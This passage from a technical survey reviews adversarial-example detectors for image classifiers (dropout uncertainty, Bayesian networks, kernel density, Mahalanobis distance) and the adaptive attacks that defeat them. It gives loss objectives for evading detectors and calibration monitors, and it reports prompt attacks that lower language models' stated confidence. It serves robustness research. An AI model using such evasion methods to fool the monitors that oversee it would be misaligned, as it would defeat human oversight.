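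They also compared entropy and mutual information on blended pairs of digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits produces a double exposure unlike anything in the training data. Blending their codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, produces something that looks handwritten but could be either digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. A detector based on entropy would raise false alarms on sloppy handwriting. The argument for mutual information is that adversarial examples, like double exposures, lie away from the thin set of natural-looking images (the *manifold*), and that plausible networks should disagree about such images.

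Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Ordinary attacks push the wrong class's probability towards 1, which lowers the entropy and therefore the upper limit on mutual information, even when they don't target it. The variance score has a similar limit. No probability vector has a squared length above 1, so if the averaged prediction has confidence $c$, the score is at most $1 - c^2$. When $c$ is 0.99, the limit is 0.0199, however many passes the detector makes.

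### The dropout detector and its re-test

Feinman and colleagues ran 50 dropout passes per image and flagged images with a high variance score. They attacked images with FGSM, BIM, JSMA (which changes a pair of pixels at a time), and an L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (which limits the number of changed pixels). The table gives the share of attacked images with higher variance than their originals.

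| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong answer | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well beyond it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The 4.0% figure is the worrying one because nobody designed that attack to fool a dropout detector. The attack kept altering the input after the label had changed, and by the end the predictions from the dropout passes varied less on the wrong answer than they had on the right one. Feinman and colleagues' full detector combines the variance with a kernel density score, partly because the two cover different cases.

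Carlini and Wagner re-tested the dropout score on its own, with 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples at a false positive rate below 1%. When the attacker used their L2 attack and was unaware of the detector, the score caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The 95% is consistent with the 4.0%, because an attack that finds the nearest wrong answer tends to stop close to the decision boundary.

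Their first adaptive attack failed. They added an "adversarial" class to the classifier, with a logit that exceeded all the others whenever the variance passed the threshold, and ran the usual search for an image that would get some other label. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. This happened because the variance depends on softmax values rather than logits, so once again no single constant $c$ worked for the whole search.

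The attack that worked ignores the variance altogether. It draws $K$ copies of the network, each with its own fixed dropout selection, and adds up the usual margin loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

An image that every copy gives the target label will very probably get that label on any new dropout pass too, so the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST the mean L2 distortion was 3.68, against 2.05 for the undefended network, which is large enough that people can begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1, about five times the baseline but still imperceptible. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, which range from 0 to 1, that distortion would change each value by only about 0.02.

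Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called this the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was "not completely broken". Even an attacker who knows every weight can't predict the defender's random selections, so the attack has to work on practically all of them, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer to an unseen network need about four times the usual distortion, and Carlini and Wagner give this as the reason for the large increase. On MNIST, examples made for one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Raising the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. Randomness had removed most of the advantage of knowing the weights, so the attack relied on transfer. Carlini and Wagner thought that a randomised detector might work if someone found a way to prevent transfer.

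### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Smith and Gal also tested on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet (a standard deep image classifier) pretrained on ImageNet, retrained its last part with dropout, and made 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The attacks were BIM, FGSM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which is BIM with a running average of past gradients. The table gives AUROCs for attacks that changed the label, at the smaller of two L-infinity budgets.

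| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.490 | 0.465 | 0.497 |
| BIM | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.733 |
| MIM | 0.319 | 0.041 | 0.669 |

Entropy did far worse than guessing against the repeated-step attacks, so the averaged prediction was nearly always more certain on attacked photographs than on the others. Mutual information did better, but 0.733 is a weak result when the attacker isn't trying to lower it. BIM changed the label 90.0% of the time with dropout on and 75.7% with it off, so this experiment hardly supports Smith and Gal's conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. They do report, however, that dropout lowered this network's accuracy, possibly because the dropout rate was too high for the few features that distinguish cats from dogs.

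Dropout is vulnerable partly because it only approximates a Bayesian network. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder with a two-number code to draw a map of digit images, and measured the dropout network's mutual information at each point. The map looked sensible near the training digits, but further out it had holes where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. Variational methods such as dropout tend to settle on one group of similar networks and miss other groups that fit the data equally well, so the dropout passes can all share a mistake.

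Training several dropout networks from different starting points and pooling their passes should cover more of the posterior, and this did fill some of the holes in the uncertainty estimates. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) measured the improvement. On MNIST, pooling four networks cut MIM's success rate from 37% to 26% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but at 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%. On cats and dogs, with a different architecture, pooling five networks raised the AUROC of mutual information on successful attacks from 0.61 to 0.74.

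### Would an ideal Bayesian network have adversarial examples?

If crude approximation is the problem, exact Bayesian uncertainty might solve it. Gal and Smith proved a theorem to this effect for two-class classifiers under two conditions. The network's output must not change under transformations that leave the data distribution unchanged (such as shifting an image slightly), and its uncertainty must rise fast enough away from the training data.

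The proof is short. An idealised network gives probability exactly 1 or 0 to every training input, according to its label. Its output is continuous, so around each training input there is a ball in which the output stays within some small $\epsilon$ of that value, and the label stays the same. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires

$$I(x) > H(\epsilon)$$

where $H(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it too exceeds $H(\epsilon)$, and this forces the predicted probability to lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. Every input therefore either gets the label of a training input close to it or gets a low-confidence answer, and neither counts as an adversarial example.

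Without the condition about similar inputs, the theorem would be trivial, because a network that accepted only near-copies of its training images would qualify. Gal and Smith illustrate this with an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A Bayesian network with no built-in symmetry would have no adversarial examples, but it would output "don't know" for almost every point on either sphere. If the network treats all rotations of a point alike, it can classify every point on both spheres after training on one point from each. Nobody can list all such symmetries for photographs.

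The proof depends mainly on the condition about uncertainty, which requires the network to be unsure everywhere that a confident mistake could happen. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith don't claim that such a network exists, and they say that in some models uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. The same proof covers other idealised models that can recognise unfamiliar inputs, including RBF networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, so it isn't specific to Bayesian methods.

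To see how close a real network could come, they trained one by HMC on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They made the images with a generative model so that they would know the true density of each one. Mutual information was high where density was low, as the theorem requires. They then attacked the network with MIM, drawing new weights from the posterior for every gradient step, and compared the attack with random noise of the same size. The table shows how often the label changed.

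| Network | Attack, budget 0.1 | Noise, 0.1 | Attack, budget 0.2 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 14% | 10% | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 97% | 3% |

Against the HMC network, the attack was only a little more effective than noise. The HMC network's predictions on attacked images were also much less certain, with an average entropy of 0.59 at the larger budget, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network. This is the best evidence for the Bayesian approach, but the task was very small, and noise alone changed the HMC network's answers far more often than the ordinary network's. MIM is also designed only to change the label, and an attacker who wanted low uncertainty as well would use a different search.

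### Attacks that aim at Bayesian uncertainty

Kathrin Grosse's group in Saarbrücken ran such a search, after starting out hopeful. They worked with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that needs no neural network but is closely related, since a Bayesian network with one hidden layer turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even untuned thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the uncertainty into the attack:

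$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{unc}(x)$$

The attack must make the model mislabel an input with high confidence while being no more uncertain than it was about the original. On Gaussian processes trained to tell apart two digits, two kinds of clothing, or spam and ordinary email, the attack always succeeded, apart from a confidence of 0.948 that fell just short of the 0.95 target. The limit on uncertainty barely increased the size of the perturbation. For 3s and 8s, the average was 0.030 with the limit and 0.029 without it.

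Bayesian neural networks, which the attack had never used, misclassified many of these examples with high confidence and low uncertainty. Carlini-Wagner examples made on an ordinary network were less effective, and uncertainty still mostly separated right answers from wrong ones on them. The comparison suggests that different Bayesian models learn similar signs of uncertainty, so an attacker can make examples on one and use them against another. All the tasks had two classes and the Gaussian processes had only 750 training samples, so the result is weaker evidence about large image classifiers.

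Larger Bayesian networks are also vulnerable by default. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained a convolutional Bayesian network on MNIST by variational inference and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 2. Accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.06, and the average negative log-likelihood (the cross-entropy loss on the true label) rose from 0.12 to 16.33. A loss of 16.33 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of less than one in ten million, so averaging over the posterior did not prevent overconfidence. Among the versions they trained on simulated attacks, the best kept an accuracy of 0.70.

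Arce and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues' *Attacking Bayes* (2024) as evidence that Bayesian methods are not automatically robust, and they borrow its PGD+ attack, which uses half its steps to target the label and half to target the entropy of the prediction. PGD+ left accuracy at 0.53. When they used every step to raise entropy, accuracy was still 0.89, but accuracy doesn't measure the success of that attack because it wasn't meant to cause wrong answers.

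### Attacks on the confidence alone

An attacker may want to distort only a model's confidence and leave its answer unchanged, as Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE does. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ACE as working against all the major techniques for estimating uncertainty, not just softmax. They credit Kopetzki and colleagues with showing that Dirichlet-based models lose their reliable uncertainty estimates on perturbed inputs. The attacks in that earlier study often changed the predictions too. Ledda and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who want to mislead whatever person or program uses the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the prediction is right.

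Obadinma and colleagues' *calibration attacks* on image classifiers come in two forms. With $p_k$ for the softmax value of the predicted class $k$, they minimise

$$p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j \ \text{ (underconfidence)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - p_k \ \text{ (overconfidence)}$$

and stop before the label changes.

Accuracy tests cannot detect any of this. Accuracy, per-class error rates and the table of which classes get mistaken for which all depend only on the network's top class for each input, so an attack that leaves every top class unchanged does not affect them. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly, with a confidence of 0.99 on the right answers and 0.55 on the wrong ones, and an operator accepts answers above 0.9. All eight accepted answers are right. If an attacker swaps the two confidence levels, accuracy is still 80%, but the operator accepts only two answers,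 both wrong.

Measuring calibration on clean test images doesn't show how well calibrated a network is under attack. The operator would have to measure it on attacked inputs with known correct labels, which are usually unavailable once the network is in use. A sudden shift in average confidence might reveal an attack on every input, but would be unlikely to reveal an attack on only a few.

Dang and colleagues applied these attacks to graph neural networks in June 2026. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment network, using the connections between them. In their setup, the attacker can only add or remove connections to the target node. A fraudster could connect to well-trusted accounts so that the network labels the fraudulent account legitimate even more confidently. The fraudster could also change the account's connections until its fraud score drops from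 99% to 60% and no longer triggers action.

The attack is harder on graphs because a connection is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly, and a single change may flip the label. The underconfidence objective also raises the probability of the runner-up class, which makes a flip more likely. Dang and colleagues instead push the whole prediction towards an even split between the classes, avoid changes that would probably flip the label, and switch to restoring the label if it flips anyway. Their search keeps several candidate graphs at once. In a comparison on 100 nodes, this method lowered confidence every time, by 0.364 on average. A plain gradient attack succeeded on 76 nodes, with an average drop of 0.285. Random changes to connections also worked every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, so much of the effect doesn't depend on choosing the changes carefully.

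The damage to calibration varied a lot. On PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, the underconfidence attack raised the ECE of a classifier calibrated by temperature scaling from 0.055 to 0.135. On Cora, another citation network, the ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.089. DCGC, which calibrates by adjusting the weights of the graph's connections, had an ECE of 0.028 on Cora under the same attack.

Dang and colleagues also ask how bad such an attack could get. A perfect underconfidence attack with $K$ classes would bring every confidence down to $1/K$, so the ECE would be

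$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathrm{accuracy} - \frac{1}{K}$$

The attack therefore does more harm to more accurate networks, because it lowers their confidence in more right answers. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, the ECE would be 0.8, far above any ECE in the experiments. They state that a perfect overconfidence attack also does more harm to more accurate networks, but this doesn't fit the usual definition of ECE. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, so its ECE is 0 if it is always right. The measured effects of their overconfidence attack were mostly small, with ECEs between 0.018 and 0.088.

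Attackers can also shift the confidence that language models state in words or percentages. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) cut average stated confidence by up to 30% with small changes to prompts or added trigger words. They tested mainly two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Random synonym swaps, word swaps and deletions in the questions lowered stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, and the average drop over all questions was 7.6 percentage points. The attacks often changed answers as well, and in some settings they did so for every affected question that the model had first answered correctly. Most of the defences they tried had no effect or made the problem worse.

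## Density in representation space: kernel density and Mahalanobis distance

Dropout and ensembles compare a network's answer with the answers of similar networks, which may share its mistakes. A detector can instead compare the input with the training data. If a network labels an image "truck", the detector checks whether the image's representation resembles those of the trucks in the training set. It does so by estimating how densely training representations are packed around the image's representation.

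### The off-manifold hypothesis

Feinman and colleagues built their density detector on the same assumption as the argument for mutual information, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural-looking images. Researchers usually picture this manifold as having far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Feinman and colleagues drew on work by Gardner and colleagues, who changed an image's actual content by moving it carefully along the manifold. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change that content, so Feinman and colleagues reasoned that it must push the image off the manifold.

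Moving along the data manifold doesn't always change what an image shows. If the truck in a photograph is shifted slightly to the left, the result is still a natural photograph of a truck, but a classifier might get it wrong. The claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold is therefore an empirical hypothesis, and examples that stay on the manifold are a problem for any detector that relies on that claim.

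Even if the hypothesis is true, detection depends on where the altered image ends up. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The image is far from the training data of the class that the network now predicts. Its density under that class is low, so a density score should catch it.
- The image is close to that class's data and also close to the decision boundary. Density may miss it, but the dropout score may catch it.
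- The image is close to that class's data and far from the boundary, in a pocket of wrong answers. Both scores are likely to miss it.

One way to test the hypothesis is to check whether a set of adversarial examples differs statistically from a set of natural images. Kathrin Grosse's group had proposed such a test, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two samples. When Carlini and Wagner re-ran it on examples from their own attack, it found no significant difference with sets of 100 images. On CIFAR-10 it found none even with all 10,000 images in the test set. The test could have missed a difference, because it uses an approximation and works on raw pixels, where distances mean little. Density detectors work on representations instead, in the hope that a network's later layers have straightened the manifold and separated the classes.

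### Kernel density

For an image $x$ that the network labels $t$, Feinman and colleagues take the representation $\phi(x)$ from the last hidden layer and compare it with those of the training images of class $t$, the set $X_t$. Averaged over that set, their score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training image adds a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its representation is nearly the same as that of $x$ and close to 0 if the two are far apart. The detector flags images with a low total. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the score grow with distance. This must be a slip, since their version of the detector also flags low scores.

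The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. A training image at distance 2 adds 0.018 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.78 when $\sigma = 4$. If the bandwidth is too small, the density has a spike at each training image and gaps in between, so the detector rejects good images that fall in the gaps. If it is too large, the density is smooth and high nearly everywhere, and the detector misses attacks. People usually choose the value that makes the training data most likely. More training data allow a smaller bandwidth, because the gaps are narrower.

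Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the original class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. They interpreted this as the image leaving the original class's manifold and approaching the wrong class's without reaching it. But the density under the wrong class was still rising, which suggests an attack can continue until it is high enough.

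They then compared the density of each attacked image with that of its original. The second and third columns below give the share of attacked images that had the lower density. The last two give the AUROC of the full detector, which combines density with dropout variance.

| Attack | Lower density, MNIST | Lower density, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 70.1% | 0.906 | 0.722 |
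| BIM, stopped at the first wrong answer | 98.0% | 76.4% | 0.972 | 0.811 |
| BIM, continued well beyond it | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.821 | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 91.5% | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 98.4% | 92.4% | 0.979 | 0.922 |

The third row shows why combining the two scores helps. On CIFAR-10, the longer BIM attack evaded the dropout score but lowered the density of nearly all the images. Over all five attacks together, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The images counted as clean included some with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not simply responding to any disturbance.

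A logistic regression combines the two scores by adding them with learned weights. To train it, Feinman and colleagues attacked every correctly classified training image with the same attacks they later used in the test, but a real attacker could use a different one.

### The re-test and the two datasets

Carlini and Wagner tested the density score alone against the L2 version of their attack, with an attacker unaware of the detector. The score detected the attacks on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a *higher* density than their originals. For those images, any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the adversarial example.

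In the table above, a Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images, which seems to contradict this. But the two experiments used different networks and attacks of very different sizes. The L0 attack in the table changes a few pixels by a lot, and its average L2 distortion was 2.70. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average of only 0.169, about a sixteenth as much. So the low densities in the first experiment may partly reflect attacks that were much larger than necessary.

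On MNIST the attacker had to take the detector into account. The adaptive attack adds a penalty for low density to the usual objective:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\Big(\ell(x') + \max\big(-\log K(x') - \gamma,\; 0\big)\Big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training set. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually catches, and then modifies that image to raise its density. Splitting the search into two phases allows a different value of $c$ in each. To save time, Carlini and Wagner initially estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images.

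The attack succeeded, but the detector raised the mean L2 distortion it needed from 2.05 on the undefended network to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice the changes. Keeping the detector's data secret didn't help. When the defender computed densities from 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack worked equally well at the same distortion.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference between the datasets to the kind of classifier the detector resembles. Kernel density scoring in effect applies a nearest-neighbour classifier to a neural network's representations, and earlier work had found that a very similar method, a support vector machine with the same Gaussian kernel, resists attacks on MNIST. Such classifiers do well when the images in a class are very alike. Handwritten 3s differ far less than photographs of trucks, so a small change can take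 a 3 outside the normal range. Clean CIFAR-10 test images are probably so varied that many already have a low density.

Another of their re-tests supports this. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had detected attacks with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and least. On MNIST, adversarial examples stood out in the directions of least variation. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels at the border of the image. In natural digits these are almost always completely black, so the last 74 of the 784 directions account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly. MNIST attacks are off the manifold in this sense, but an attacker can avoid leaving it by not changing the border. On CIFAR-10, the same analysis found no difference between adversarial and natural images.

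### Training the representations to suit the detector

The kernel density score was tested and re-tested on networks trained only to classify. If the representations in these networks are too spread out for a density score, a different training loss could make them tighter. Pang, Du and colleagues (2018) proposed such a loss, which they call reverse cross-entropy, in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*.

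Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a high softmax value for the right class and doesn't care how the rest is divided among the wrong ones. A truck may come out as 97% truck with the other 3% nearly all on "car", or with the 3% spread evenly. Reverse cross-entropy trains the network towards a target $R$ that is zero for the right class and equal for all the others. With $K$ classes and true label $y$,

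$$R_y = 0, \qquad R_j = \frac{1}{K-1} \ \text{ for } j \neq y, \qquad J_R(x,y) = -\sum_j R_j \log F(x)_j$$

With four classes, the target for the first class is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the network learns to give the right class the *lowest* logit. After training, reversing the sign of all the logits before applying softmax gives the right class the highest probability.

The loss is useful because it treats the wrong classes equally. The logits are linear functions of the last representation, so making $K-1$ of them equal imposes $K-2$ linear equations on it. With ten classes, each class's representations must satisfy eight such equations, at least approximately, which confines them to a thinner region than ordinary training does. An adversarial example that crosses the boundary without satisfying the equations for its new class should have a low kernel density. Pang and colleagues reported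 better detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with ordinary training, including against attackers who knew about the detector. But the loss only shapes the representations of clean images and doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move a representation, so a strong enough attack could still reach the thin region of another class.

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST to place each digit's representation near a fixed centre. They then used PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, to move the representations of other digits towards that centre. The adversarial representations formed their own clusters, which overlapped the clusters of clean images with the same label. The researchers found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three networks with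 other detection methods. The overlaps appear in two-dimensional maps that distort distances, so they are only rough evidence, but they count against the idea that adversarial examples scatter into the empty space between classes.

Joe and colleagues' remedy was to give adversarial images their own cluster. At each training step, they attack the current network by moving images towards the centre of a wrong class. If the result is close enough to that centre to pass the detector, they relabel it "adversarial" and train the network to send it to a separate centre. If the attack fails, the image keeps its original label. Each class has its own distance threshold, set to reject 1% of clean images. In tests with seven attacks, some of them adaptive, the method lowered the worst-case attack success rate by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, compared with existing detectors.

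### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in the space of representations alike. But representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a deviation of a given size is much stranger in the second kind. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take this into account by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class. Given $N$ training images, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, they compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

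$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

and the confidence score is $M(x) = -\min_c d_c^2(x)$. Under the Gaussian model, this is twice the log density under the nearest class, apart from a constant. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so small deviations count heavily where the training data hardly vary.

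In a simple example, a representation has two numbers, and the two classes have means (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Point | Squared distance from class 1 | Squared distance from class 2 | Softmax confidence in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5) | 25 + 25 = 50 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 0.999994 |
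| (5, 0) | 25 + 0 = 25 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.999994 |

The two points are about equally far from the mean of class 2 in Euclidean distance, at 1.12 and 1, but their Mahalanobis distances differ sharply. If the Gaussian model is right, only 5% of natural points have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 6.0 from their own class mean, so a detector with that threshold accepts (5, 0) and rejects (5, 0.5).

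The softmax column comes from the classifier that fits this Gaussian model, assuming that both classes are equally common. Its logit gap is half the difference between the two squared distances, which is 12 for both points. The deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to both squared distances, so it cancels and has no effect on softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis score is attractive because it does reflect this deviation. However, because the deviation cancels in the logit gap, an attacker can remove it without affecting the label. Reducing the second number from 0.5 to 0.22 is enough to get under the threshold.

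Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection with softmax. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax over linear functions of the representation. The reverse doesn't hold, since other distributions lead to the same form, and the researchers claim only that a softmax network's representations might be Gaussian. In support, they found that labelling images by the nearest class in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

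The full method has two further parts. Before scoring an image, the detector changes it slightly in the direction that raises its score:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

This step has the same form as a gradient-sign attack but makes the input look more normal. It helps if it has a larger effect on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. At the end of each of the network's main blocks, the detector also averages each feature over the image, which keeps the covariance matrix small, and then computes a score $M_\ell$. It returns the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$.

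In a test where a CIFAR-10 network had to reject unfamiliar images of house numbers, the basic score had an AUROC of 0.939. The adjustment alone raised it to 0.983, using several layers instead raised it to 0.984, and combining the two raised it to 0.991.

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression, so the detector needs examples of what it should reject. For adversarial detection, Lee and colleagues trained the regression on 10% of the test images and attacked versions of them, then tested it on the rest. In one set of experiments they used the same attack for training and testing, and in the other they trained only on FGSM. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The comparison method combines kernel density with softmax confidence, and DeepFool is an attack that searches for a small perturbation that crosses the nearest decision boundary.

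| Attack | Density and softmax, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | Density and softmax, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.823 | 0.996 | 0.162 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.916 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.559 | 0.958 | 0.563 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector outperformed its rival by a wide margin on most attacks, and it kept most of its performance on new attacks when trained only on FGSM. The rival scored just 0.162 on BIM, probably because FGSM often leaves confidence moderate, so the regression learned to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, whereas BIM drives confidence up. The hardest attack for the Mahalanobis detector was DeepFool, which changes images very little. Across two network designs and three datasets, its AUROC on DeepFool ranged from 0.776 to 0.957 when it was trained on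 that attack, and from 0.722 to 0.935 when it was trained only on FGSM.

The paper's introduction gives its headline figure, 95.8%, as the share of Carlini-Wagner examples detected when 95% of clean images are accepted, but the results section gives it as the AUROC. All these results are for attackers unaware of the detector.

### Where the Mahalanobis signal comes from

The assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix is doubtful. Softmax networks compare representations largely by direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards in a different direction, and a single matrix can't describe all of their shapes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, therefore asked why the score works.

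They split the distance into parts. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the representations along the $i$-th principal direction and $u_i$ is the deviation of $x$ along it, then

$$d^2(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the last representation has 512 such directions, and the nine with the most variance contain nearly all the information needed for classification. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only those nine, as high as with all 512. It reached 20.5% using only the other 503, compared with 10% for guessing.

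Detection depended more on the other 503 directions. When the task was to reject house numbers, they gave an AUROC of 0.941, slightly higher than the full distance, while the nine leading directions gave 0.881. FGSM examples also varied more than clean images in directions where clean images hardly vary. So real networks behave much like the two-dimensional example, where the attack can be detected from the second number even though that number has no influence on the label.

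Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the classes, fitting one Gaussian to all the training images and measuring the distance from the overall mean. In adversarial detection on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this version had an AUROC of 0.958 on Carlini-Wagner examples, against 0.959 for the original method in their tests, and 0.910 against 0.914 on DeepFool. The classes added little in most settings, with exceptions such as DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.735 without them. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts a low density *under the predicted class*, but the detector mostly measures whether an image is unusual in general.

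Lee and colleagues see their method as a stronger version of an earlier detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, which looked for unusual principal components in a network's convolutional layers. That detector did badly when Carlini and Wagner re-tested it, even against an attacker unaware of it. Its first stage caught 62% of attacks on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 40%. Lee and colleagues' results are much better, so a detector's success evidently depends a lot on how it measures the signal. But if the signal lies in directions that hardly affect the label, an attacker should be able to erase it and keep the wrong answer.

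### Borji's experiment with large perturbations

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji tested how easily an attacker can erase this signal. The images have large perturbations and keep their original label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The attack lowers the classification loss for the true class while keeping the image at least a certain L2 distance from the original. The image becomes coloured noise, but the network still gives the original answer with a confidence of about 1. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones.

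Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images, using images that had not been used to fit the detector. The table gives the share of images flagged for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53% | 70% |
| Ordinary PGD adversarial examples | 0% | 98% |
| Large perturbation, attacker unaware of the detector | 0% | 100% |
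| Large perturbation, adaptive attacker | 0% | 0% |

The energy score also flagged 0% of the heavily altered images when the attacker was unaware of the detector. Expected calibration error was near zero because the network's answers counted as right and its confidence was near 1. A monitoring system that relied on any of these measures would not detect a problem.

The adaptive attacker minimises

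$$J(x', y) + \lambda\, d(x')$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, under the same requirement to stay far from the original image. A weight of $\lambda = 0.001$ was enough to bring detection from 100% to 0%. The network still gave the original label every time, and the L2 distortion barely changed, from 12.02 to 12.05. The attack didn't even need the detector's exact parameters, since a second detector fitted to different data also flagged nothing. Too large a weight did cause trouble. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the network kept the original label on only 77% of images, and at 0.1 on 16%.

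Most variations on the detector failed in the same way. When an attack targeted the last hidden layer, a detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of images, but targeting both layers reduced this to 0% as well. A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist every attack, but Borji found that it also flagged 77% of clean images it had not been fitted to. A nearest-neighbour detector based on the angle between representations flagged none of the heavily altered images, even without an adaptive attack.

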